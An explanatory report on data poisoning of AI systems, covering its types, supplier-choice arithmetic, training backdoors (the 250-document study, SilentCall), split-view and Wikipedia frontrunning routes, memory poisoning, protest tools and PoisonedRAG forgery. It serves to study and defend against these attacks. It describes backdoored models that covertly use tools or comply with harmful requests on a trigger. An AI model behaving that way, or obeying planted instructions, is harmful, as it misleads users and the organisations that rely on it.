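# Types of data poisoning: false claims, shaped inputs and the steering of organisational decisions

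## What counts as data poisoning and how its types are sorted

Data poisoning means deliberately changing the data that an AI system learns from, looks up, remembers or reads in order to change the system's output. The data can be web pages, customer reviews, spreadsheets, sensor readings or an assistant's saved notes. Poisoned data can still be true. Someone who copies a true claim onto fifty websites, or keeps a true complaint out of a database, may change a system's answer as much as someone who invents a document.

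Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In the spam case, researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on those messages learned to associate the ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

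### Where data act on an AI system

Data affect a current AI system in four places: training, retrieval, memory and the context. Suppose a manufacturer uses an assistant to help choose its suppliers, and a buyer asks it about a firm called B.

Anything the assistant's model knew before the question came from training. A developer shows the model a very large collection of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the examples well. For large language models, the kind behind chatbots, developers scrape much of the collection from the public web and then add smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. After training, the model no longer consults the examples. Whatever it learned from them about B is stored as a pattern across the parameters, which nobody can check for errors by reading.

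When someone asks the question, a search component retrieves documents about B from the manufacturer's files or the web and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and like it because they can update the information an assistant uses by swapping documents, without retraining.

Memory is smaller and more personal. It consists of notes that an assistant stores in one session and reads in later ones. According to *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, these notes usually include a user's preferred formats, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as one to cite sources in every research summary.

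The context is the text and data the model processes to produce one answer. It includes the developer's instructions, the buyer's question, the retrieved documents and any relevant notes from memory. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The model can therefore treat a sentence in B's brochure as an instruction. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

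Retrieved text and stored memories affect a model only through its context, while training affects everything the model does. Poisoning in these places also differs in how many people it affects and how long it lasts. A forged line in one context corrupts one answer. A false note in memory affects one user until somebody deletes it. A forged web page affects everyone whose assistant fetches it, and a poisoned training set affects every user until the developer retrains or repairs the model.

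### The dispute over the word

Specialists disagree about how many of these places the word "poisoning" covers. Vassilev and colleagues, who proposed a standard vocabulary for the field in March 2025, limit it to the training stage. They define data poisoning as inserting or modifying training data, and model poisoning as tampering with the model's parameters or the training process. An attacker who alters a document that a finished model will fetch has a different capability, which they call resource control. They classify the resulting attack as indirect prompt injection, which normally means an instruction that someone other than the user has placed in material the model will read.

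Microsoft applied the word "poisoning" to AI assistants' memory in February 2026, after its researchers found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant self-promoting notes there. The researchers define memory poisoning as an outsider's injection of unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. They call the promotional version "AI Recommendation Poisoning", a name taken from SEO poisoning (the manipulation of search-engine rankings) rather than from machine learning. They also compare the technique to adware, because both stay with the user and keep promoting a product.

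*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) extends the term "data poisoning" to data that a system looks up. In "indirect data poisoning", an attacker uploads a manipulated dataset to a public repository, where a research agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as search and code) may find it and draw the conclusion the attacker wanted. The attack does not alter training data or insert instructions, and it succeeded in about half of the paper's 450 test runs.

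Other titles from 2026 show how loosely the term is now used. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) applies it to training data. The subtitle of *ToxicRAG* (2026) refers to "knowledge poisoning" of retrieval systems, and that of *Hidden in Memory* (2026) to "sleeper memory poisoning". The full title of *OEP* (2026) applies the word to "locally correct" experiences that do not transfer to other situations, which implies that poisoning does not require a false record. The standard vocabulary is not entirely consistent either. Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning", the corruption of the documents behind a RAG system, as a technique of indirect prompt injection.

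A practical argument for the narrow usage is that using one term for both poisoned training data and poisoned documents makes it unclear who has to act. The developer has to clean the training data, trace their origin or retrain the model, while whoever runs the assistant has to remove a poisoned document or limit what the assistant may do with outside material. Using one term also leads people to compare success rates that have little in common, since a planted training example is a tiny part of an enormous corpus, while a planted document is one of the few that a search returns.

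However, the narrow scheme has no category that fits the forged dataset well. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a running model as the use of data channels to inject malicious instructions, and a spreadsheet with altered numbers contains no instructions. Their glossary defines prompt injection more loosely, as exploiting the way untrusted input is combined with a trusted prompt. That definition could stretch to cover the spreadsheet, but then one defence against prompt injection, filtering instructions out of third-party data, would have nothing to filter.

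The broad usage also fits how organisations encounter the problem. A buyer who receives a bad recommendation about B cannot tell from the answer whether the cause lies in the model's parameters, a web page or a saved note. Poisoning can also spread between these places, since a forged page that assistants look up this month may enter a training set next year. On balance, the broad sense is more useful for studying decisions, provided the narrow sense keeps its own name, "training poisoning".

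This definition makes data poisoning hard to separate from ordinary persuasion, since assistants may read any honest advertisement on the web. The definition requires a deliberate change to the data and the aim of altering a system's output, so it excludes a supplier who writes a flattering brochure for human customers. It is harder to classify a supplier who writes the same true brochure so that assistants will retrieve it ahead of critical sources. Such cases can fairly be called input shaping, which means controlling which data reach a system, or in what form, to influence its decision, whether or not any of the data are false.

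Accidents don't count as data poisoning under either usage. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracies and design flaws that arise without an adversary. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from four countries, covers unintended errors and duplicates but treats them separately from attacks. It does the same with data drift, the change over time in what a running system takes in. One of its examples of drift is a data element whose units change from miles to kilometres. Such a change could damage a delivery forecast as much as sabotage could.

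An accidental error differs from an attack because nobody aimed it. Random errors about B would hurt the firm about as often as they helped it, so they would partly cancel out. An attacker picks the records that matter, changes them all in the same direction, and tries something else when a filter catches the first attempt. Routine cleaning deals with many accidents, but an attack calls for provenance, the record of where data came from, who changed them and when. Telling the two apart is harder in a real case. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that drift is slow and attacks tend to be abrupt, but a patient attacker could defeat it by going slowly.

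### The types

It helps to sort data poisoning by what someone did to the data and by where the change now sits. What was done determines which check could expose it. For example, a fact-check can catch a forgery, but a true review that appears five times will pass. The location determines who can find and remove the change.

| Type | What someone did to the data | Where the change sits | Must a record be false? | Example with supplier B |
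|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning | Inserted, altered or relabelled examples | The training set, then the model's parameters | No | Web text written for scraping ties B's name to reliability |
| Forgery | Invented a document, review or dataset | Web pages, public repositories, company files, memory | Yes | A customer who does not exist praises B |
| Repetition and amplification | Copied one claim, or pushed it up the rankings | Many pages or records at once | No | One real review appears on five sites |
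| Selection and framing | Withheld true records, or reworded and reordered them | The collection that the system searches, or the context | No | B's complaints never reach the database |
| Planted instruction | Wrote a command into material the system reads | Web pages, emails, links, memory, the context | No | Hidden text orders assistants to recommend B |
| Falsified measurement | Changed a reading, or what the instrument senses | Sensor feeds, logs, databases | Yes | A late delivery carries an on-time stamp |

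The table defines training poisoning by where the poisoned data ends up and the other types by what the attacker does, so its rows can overlap. A forged review that ends up in a training corpus, for example, belongs in two rows. It should be classed as training poisoning, because deleting the review no longer undoes its effect. Real campaigns also mix types. The promotional links that Microsoft found contained an instruction to remember a company, and the most aggressive also included complete marketing copy for the assistant to store. Gyevnár and colleagues paired altered data with misleading descriptions of it.

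### How this compares with the published lists

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Their scheme also covers many attacks that are not poisoning, such as the theft of a model's parameters. Falsified measurements are closest to what they call evasion, the alteration of an input to a finished model. The measurements become poisoning if the system later retrains on them, and Vassilev and colleagues mention detectors in industrial plants that face this risk. Their index has no entry for repetition or omission, but they do mention the suppression of sources as a possible effect of an injected prompt.

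The NSA guidance is for organisations that run AI systems. Its three headings are the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It uses the term data poisoning for training datasets, but treats maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage from collection to daily operation, so it partly agrees with each side of the dispute. It also warns that an attacker can put a system at risk by modifying the metadata, the descriptions that accompany a dataset.

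MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, separates the act from the place much as the table does. Microsoft classifies the promotional links under two ATLAS entries, "LLM Prompt Injection" for how the command runs and "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory" for how it persists.

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts attacks by their target. Its six classes cover material that acts on an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the interaction of many agents, and the human who oversees the agent. Planted instructions appear in several classes, under hidden web text and under commands that take over the agent's actions. Forged documents and poisoned notes belong to memory and learning. The list covers data that are slanted without being false more fully than NIST's does. It has entries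 for loaded phrasing and for the Sybil attack, which is similar to repetition and involves one party running many invented identities. It has no separate class for tampering with a model's original training data, although the background section counts both this and the corruption of RAG memory as data poisoning.

### A worked case: is supplier B reliable?

A small calculation shows what each type changes. Let the assistant weigh two possibilities, that B is reliable and that it is not. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives

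final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds that B is reliable before anyone looks at the reports. Each likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable that report is if B is reliable than if B is unreliable. The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent of one another given whether B is reliable.

Suppose a reliable supplier earns a favourable review two times in three and an unreliable one earns it one time in three. Each favourable review then doubles the odds that a supplier is reliable, and each unfavourable one halves them. B has 20 genuine reviews, 8 favourable and 12 unfavourable. If the odds start at 1:1, they end at 2⁸ × (1/2)¹² = 1/16, or 1:16, which is a probability of 1 in 17, about 6%. If the firm buys only from suppliers with better than even odds of being reliable, the assistant should advise against B.

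Now let someone want B to look acceptable, and ask how much they must change to bring the odds up to even.

Training poisoning alters the model's prior. If the model starts with odds of 16:1 in B's favour, the same 20 reviews bring those odds down only to 1:1. Every review is genuine and none is missing, so an inspector who reads them all will find nothing wrong.

If each favourable review doubles the odds, four invented ones multiply them by 2⁴, which is enough. Copying one real favourable review to four more sites can inflate the odds by the same factor without any invented text, because a system that counts all five reviews doubles the odds four times too many. The copies carry no new evidence, so each should count as a factor of 1.

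Selection leaves factors out of the calculation. Hiding 4 of the 12 unfavourable reviews leaves 8 favourable reviews against 8 unfavourable ones. Hiding 8 raises the odds to 16:1, a probability of 94%, even though every remaining review is genuine.

A false measurement changes the value of a factor already in the product. If some of the 20 reports come from scanners that log whether a delivery arrived on time, changing one of their bad reports to a good one replaces 1/2 with 2, which multiplies the odds by four. Two altered scans therefore raise the odds as much as four forged reports.

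A planted instruction can make the assistant recommend B even though the odds remain 1:16, because it replaces the rule that turns odds into advice. But milder wording, such as a note to treat B's own website as a trusted source, again changes a factor's value, because it gives whatever B publishes more weight than it deserves.

This formula is a way to tally evidence and does not describe how a language model computes. A model produces text from everything in its context at once, without an explicit prior about B or any multiplication of ratios. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but Franklin and colleagues cite research in which models performed worse when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input. Framing fits the formula badly for a similar reason. A true review in warmer words reports the same delivery and should keep the same ratio, so any effect the wording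 has on the answer is a fault in how the system processes text.

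## Poisoning the data a model is trained on

In the supplier calculation, training poisoning changed the prior odds, the one factor that nobody can check by reading B's reviews. Because of the arithmetic of training, an outsider can sometimes change those odds with a few hundred web pages, even though a large training set contains billions of documents.

### How a few examples can move a model

Developers train a model in steps. At each step the training software takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error on each one, and adds the changes together:

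change in parameters = (η / b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_b are the changes that would improve the model's performance on each example, and η, the learning rate, keeps the step small. The sum doesn't distinguish clean examples from poisoned ones. If the two groups would change a parameter in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel and the parameter usually moves in the direction of the larger group. The poisoned examples alone determine a parameter's value if the clean ones have no effect on it.

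A toy model with two parameters, u and v, makes this exact. Let the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a bad output be

log-odds = u + v × t

where t is 1 if the input contains a certain rare phrase and 0 if it does not. The pull of any example on v is proportional to t. A clean example without the phrase therefore contributes exactly zero to v, and so do a billion of them. Suppose the clean data hold u at −6, which makes the bad output roughly a 1-in-400 event, and let η / b be 0.05. About 140 poisoned examples that pair the phrase with the bad output then bring its odds to even. About 560 bring its probability to 95%, whatever the size of the clean dataset.

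It is much harder to make a common phrase trigger the bad output. If 10,000 clean examples contain the phrase and continue normally, 250 poisoned ones make up 2.4% of the examples containing it, and a fully trained model will give the bad output about 2.4% of the time when it sees the phrase. An attacker therefore gets the most effect from each document by choosing a phrase that nobody uses, or a subject that few people write about, such as an obscure supplier rather than Boeing.

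Real networks have billions of parameters that serve many purposes, so clean training can disturb what a model has learned about a phrase even if the phrase never appears in the clean data. The toy model illustrates why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share, but only experiments can show how far that holds in real networks.

### Four kinds of training poisoning

Availability poisoning damages a model's output for everyone, as the early attacks on spam filters did. Twitter trolls did something similar to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post offensive messages after they talked to it. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Such attacks are hard to hide because ordinary users see the damage.

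Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for one chosen input and leaves its other outputs unchanged. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and trained an image model on the result. They changed only 0.00025% of the images and none of the captions. In 60% of their attempts, the model misclassified a particular picture as the category they had chosen. A second version of the attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

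Backdoor poisoning ties the bad output to a trigger, so the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Suppose a security team fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The team uses its own past alerts to teach the model to sort new ones into dangerous and harmless. An insider relabels as harmless every past alert that contains a certain machine name. The tuned model then handles most alerts correctly but labels as harmless any attack that carries the name. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) showed that a poisoned model could misclassify security alerts.

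Clean-label poisoning is a method that can serve several aims, which is why Vassilev and colleagues list it under both attacks on availability and attacks on accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines poisoning as clean-label if a person who inspects the poisoned examples would find their labels correct. A lender that retrains its credit model on its own records could face a version of this. A group of borrowers takes out forty small loans through the same new broker and repays them all, so every record is true and correctly labelled "repaid". Because the lender has no other history with that broker, the retrained model may learn that the broker's customers are safe, and the group can then apply for large loans that it does not intend to repay.

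### How poison gets into a training set

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has already placed the poisoned examples. Carlini and colleagues asked how an attacker would do that without access to the developer, and found two weaknesses in the way people share large datasets.

The first concerns datasets that are only lists of web addresses with captions. Their makers avoid distributing the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired, and anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maker of the dataset saw one image and the user receives another. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar collection.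 Older datasets are easier to attack, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M appeared in August 2022, domains hosting 0.1% of its images could already be bought for less than $1,000 in total, because the dataset had taken almost a year to collect.

The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded such old lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To see whether anyone had already tried the attack, they searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

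The second weakness, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, concerns Wikipedia. The site forbids crawlers but publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia. It copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour. An edit made just before an article is copied can therefore stay in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

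They estimated from these timings that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other language editions they examined. They added that limits on editing and bans on users' IP addresses would probably prevent anyone from poisoning that many articles. The NSA guidance of May 2025 repeats the 6.5% figure without that caveat, along with prices of roughly $1,000 for effective split-view poisoning and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. All these numbers come from the 2023 research, so the guidance is not independent confirmation of them.

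Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file that no longer match if the file changes. Checking these codes protects users from split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images that were changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had been resized or re-encoded by websites. Three newer datasets were released without hashes after the researchers had published their warning. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed delaying the release of each snapshot so that volunteers could correct it first. They estimated that a delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

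Wikipedia has also become a smaller target. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comment sections, which occur all over the web. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

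P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(crawler's text keeps the comment) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting on real websites, so their estimate leaves out spam protection that the copies do not show. They also tested only Dolma 3's filters. Using the same method, they ruled out advertisements as a route, because standard crawlers save a page before the adverts load.

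### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so that share would soon amount to more documents than an attacker could plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, except for some of the smaller ones, which were trained on half or double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through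 the data and ran each combination three times.

Every poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They tested the backdoor by comparing the perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, of the model's continuations of 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They judged that an increase of 50 was enough to indicate visibly broken text.

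With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for all model sizes, after each model had processed about the same number of poisoned documents. The toy model predicts this when the clean data never contain the trigger.

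In a second set of experiments, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, a subtler behaviour. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied how densely the poisoned examples were placed in the data. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success far better than their share of the data. Putting many of them in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

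In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned finished chat models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

These results undercut one piece of advice in the NSA guidance, which recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Extra clean data help if they cover the same question as the poisoned examples, but they do little to counter a trigger that does not appear in them.

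Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished product, because they did not put the models with the gibberish backdoor through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Producing gibberish is also very simple to learn, and a harmful action that depends on context might need many more examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that success with gibberish does not prove an attacker could install a policy of stealing data. Later papers sometimes leave out these limits. Graf and colleagues, for example, describe the 250 documents as sufficient "regardless of model or dataset size", although the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters.

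### What later experiments add

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent use a tool without the user noticing. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs, and a run succeeded if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The 250 documents therefore look like the threshold for one simple behaviour. A security team cannot rely on 250 as a safety limit, because other attacks may need more examples or fewer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on an older model, T5, that needed only about 100 to make the model treat chosen phrases as negative.

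Near the threshold, two *SilentCall* runs with identical data could end differently because of the random numbers used in training, and the usual measure of training error did not predict the outcome. The one effect of clean data was to keep the backdoor hidden. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the agent misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent tended to misbehave without the trigger too, which a tester could notice.

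The 2025 study left open whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives a partial answer. Its backdoor survived three rounds of clean training (on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable results) in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests, and gave the planted output at most 0.06% of the time on prompts without the trigger. The result depended on how the researchers wrote the poison, as a "demonstration-based" version was much weaker from the start than the "declaration-based" one that survived. Poison also made up 0.1% of the first-stage training data, about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up for the largest model in the 2025 study. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a few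 hundred documents would produce a backdoor that persists.

Graf and colleagues studied planted opinions rather than triggers. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Some of the vaccine examples included the claim that Pfizer's product had milder side effects, which shows that the method could be used to plant medical claims. The researchers then tested the models on new pairs of statements that differed only in having the company names swapped, and recorded which statement the model assigned a higher probability.

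When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the largest model favoured the planted company in 71.5% of pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, it still did so in 63.7% of pairs. The effect at that dose grew with model size, from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters, because the researchers trained larger models on more text. At that dose, the training data contained roughly 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

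Most of the planted preference disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions. The largest model's score fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for its clean counterpart. Smaller models kept more of the preference. But the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lasted through similar training in larger models. This is probably because ordinary instruction data contain many questions and comparisons that counter a one-sided opinion, but nothing about a secret trigger. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation.

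However, planted opinions are more likely to survive the preparation of training data. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. The poison in the 250-document study would probably not have survived this rewriting. An attacker therefore has to trade the strength of the poison's effect on the model against how likely it is to survive rewriting and how long its effect lasts.

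### Poison that states nothing false

The gibberish documents contained no claim that a fact-checker could reject, and the same is true of several other attacks. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a few fine-tuning examples that contain only a word of agreement, with no harmful content for a reviewer to find, can lead a model to comply with harmful requests afterwards. The model apparently learns to begin by agreeing, then uses its existing abilities to complete the answer.

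An attacker can also keep the trigger out of the data. According to Souly and colleagues, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure to write training text that taught a model the answer to a specific prompt. Neither the prompt nor the answer appeared in the text, so searching the dataset for the prompt would find nothing. The lender's forty repaid loans are a simpler example, because each is a real transaction and only their selection misleads the model.

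### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly, to punish companies that use their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, released in January 2024, which makes small changes to the pixels of an artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong content for a word. People downloaded it 250,000 times within five days. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In the original research, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a chosen prompt in the generator Stable Diffusion XL, but later studies found that such protections weaken once developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first. It is therefore well established that this kind of poisoning can work in the laboratory, but not that it damages a company's current model.

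Poison Fountain, which appeared in December 2025, targets language models. Website owners who join set up their servers to pass requests from AI crawlers to a central service, which generates a new page of faulty text or code for each request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its pages in August 2026 and had three people examine a sample of 322. They found a real defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact, in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text, and the rest was harmless.

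They then ran the pages through copies of the filters that developers use to clean training data. The code passed the filter built for StarCoder2, an open programming model, 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as genuine code from GitHub (95.0%). The text passed less often, at rates of 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% under three different sets of filters. These filters rejected text mostly for its format and never for being wrong. One rule that removed much of the text removed genuine technical manuals even more often.

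The good result for code depends on somebody first uploading the faulty code to a repository, because StarCoder2's developers took its data from code repositories and not from web pages. A tool for this exists, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much code it has uploaded.

For web pages, they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers draw training text. The crawls from January to June 2026 contained 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own address. They found none from the one independently run copy they could check. They also traced a page from Nepenthes, a related tool that traps crawlers in endless machine-made text, into FineWeb, a published training set. It was one page among more than 443 million documents.

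Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on these pages, so the effect is unknown, but it is probably small so far. Fourteen documents are far fewer than 250, and the 250 were all written to train the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from page to page, so they do not reinforce one another, and on most topics the training data also contains a large amount of correct text. However, AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect, and they may have stored many more of these pages than Common Crawl did. A campaign focused on a single rare subject would be a more serious threat than one that spreads random errors.

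### Supplier B with a poisoned prior

Suppose poisoned training data has given the manufacturer's assistant prior odds of 64:1 that B is reliable. B's 20 genuine reviews still multiply those odds by 1/16, which leaves 4:1, a probability of 80% instead of 6%. The assistant recommends B, and nothing in its context looks suspicious.

A prior of 64:1 is a strong assumption, since it takes six doublings to reach from even odds. If we treat the preference scores of Graf and colleagues as odds, which is only a rough reading, 0.1% poison multiplied the odds by about 2.3 in their largest model before instruction training and by about 1.1 afterwards. But the companies in their study were famous, and an obscure supplier would have far less clean text in its favour.

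An attacker who could reach the manufacturer's own records would have an easier task than one who writes for the whole web. If the firm fine-tunes its assistant on past purchasing decisions, the poisoned records enter at the last stage of training, so no later training dilutes them. The *SilentCall* results suggest that planting a complex behaviour might take around a thousand altered records, and the T5 attack suggests that planting a simple bias against a competitor's name might take about a hundred. But neither Souly and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues gave their models contrary documents to read alongside the question, so their results do not show how well a planted preference would persist if the model also read twelve bad reviews.

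## Forging documents and datasets that a system looks up

An attacker who cannot influence a model's training can still forge a document and leave it where an assistant will find it. This takes fewer resources than poisoning training data and works faster, because the forgery takes effect as soon as the search system indexes it. The attack is also easier to undo, since defenders only have to find and delete the document.

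### How retrieval chooses documents

A typical retrieval system compares texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small neural network, the encoder, computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system computes one for every document in advance. When a user asks a question, it goes through four steps:

1. The encoder turns the question Q into an embedding, f(Q).
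2. The system scores each document T by how well its embedding matches the question's. A common method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products: S(Q, T) = f(Q) · f(T).
3. The system copies the k documents with the highest scores into the model's context. Many experiments set k to five.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and those k documents.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about supplier B and one for how much it is about late deliveries. The question "Does B deliver on time?" might become (0.8, 0.6). B's general press release, at (1, 0), scores 0.8, and a customer's complaint about a late delivery, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A forged testimonial that covers the two subjects in the same proportions as the question scores 1, the highest possible score in this example. If k is 2, the model receives the forgery and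 the complaint.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, and web search engines also use things like a site's reputation. But the similarity score measures only what a text is about, so a false text on the right subject can still score highly.

### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the first clear account of what a forged document has to achieve. They treated forgery as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks some questions and a false answer to each, then looks for the texts that make the system give as many of those false answers as possible. A text can contribute only if it meets two conditions:

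- **Retrieval condition:** the forged text must be among the k highest-scoring documents for the question. Otherwise the model never reads it.
- **Generation condition:** after reading the forged text, the model must give the forger's answer.

For a single forged document, the chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(forgery in top k) × P(forger's answer | forgery in top k)

A text must meet both conditions to work, and the two can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question would score very well for matching it, but would contain no answer for the model to adopt. Zou and colleagues got around this by giving each text two parts, one to match the question and one to carry the false claim.

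They also simplified the generation condition by giving a model each false passage without other documents, reasoning that a passage that works alone is more likely to work among others. In use, the model reads the forgery alongside other documents, some of which may contradict it. Much of the later disagreement about this research is about how much those other documents protect the answer.

### Five forged texts among millions

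Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections, two drawn from Wikipedia (2.7 million and 5.2 million texts) and one from the web (8.8 million). They chose 100 factual questions for each collection. For each question, they used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer and five passages supporting it, each about 30 words long. In the main version of the attack, the forger could not see the collection or query either the retriever or the model.

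The system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections when it used Google's PaLM 2, and to 97%, 93% and 92% when it used GPT-4. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection, but that share hardly affects the result, because a forged text has to outrank only the few documents that address the same question.

The researchers also tried texts that served only one of the two conditions. The results for the smallest collection, with PaLM 2, show how the conditions combine:

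| What the attacker planted, five texts per question | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to match questions | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The false passage with a part that matches the question | 96% | 97% |

The fourth row is the most worrying for an organisation because its passages were ordinary false statements, with nothing added to help the retriever find them, and they still succeeded 69% of the time. The rate was 57% on the web collection and 100% on the larger Wikipedia collection, where the retriever found nearly all of them. A false passage about a subject tends to resemble questions on that subject, so a forger may not need to know anything about retrieval.

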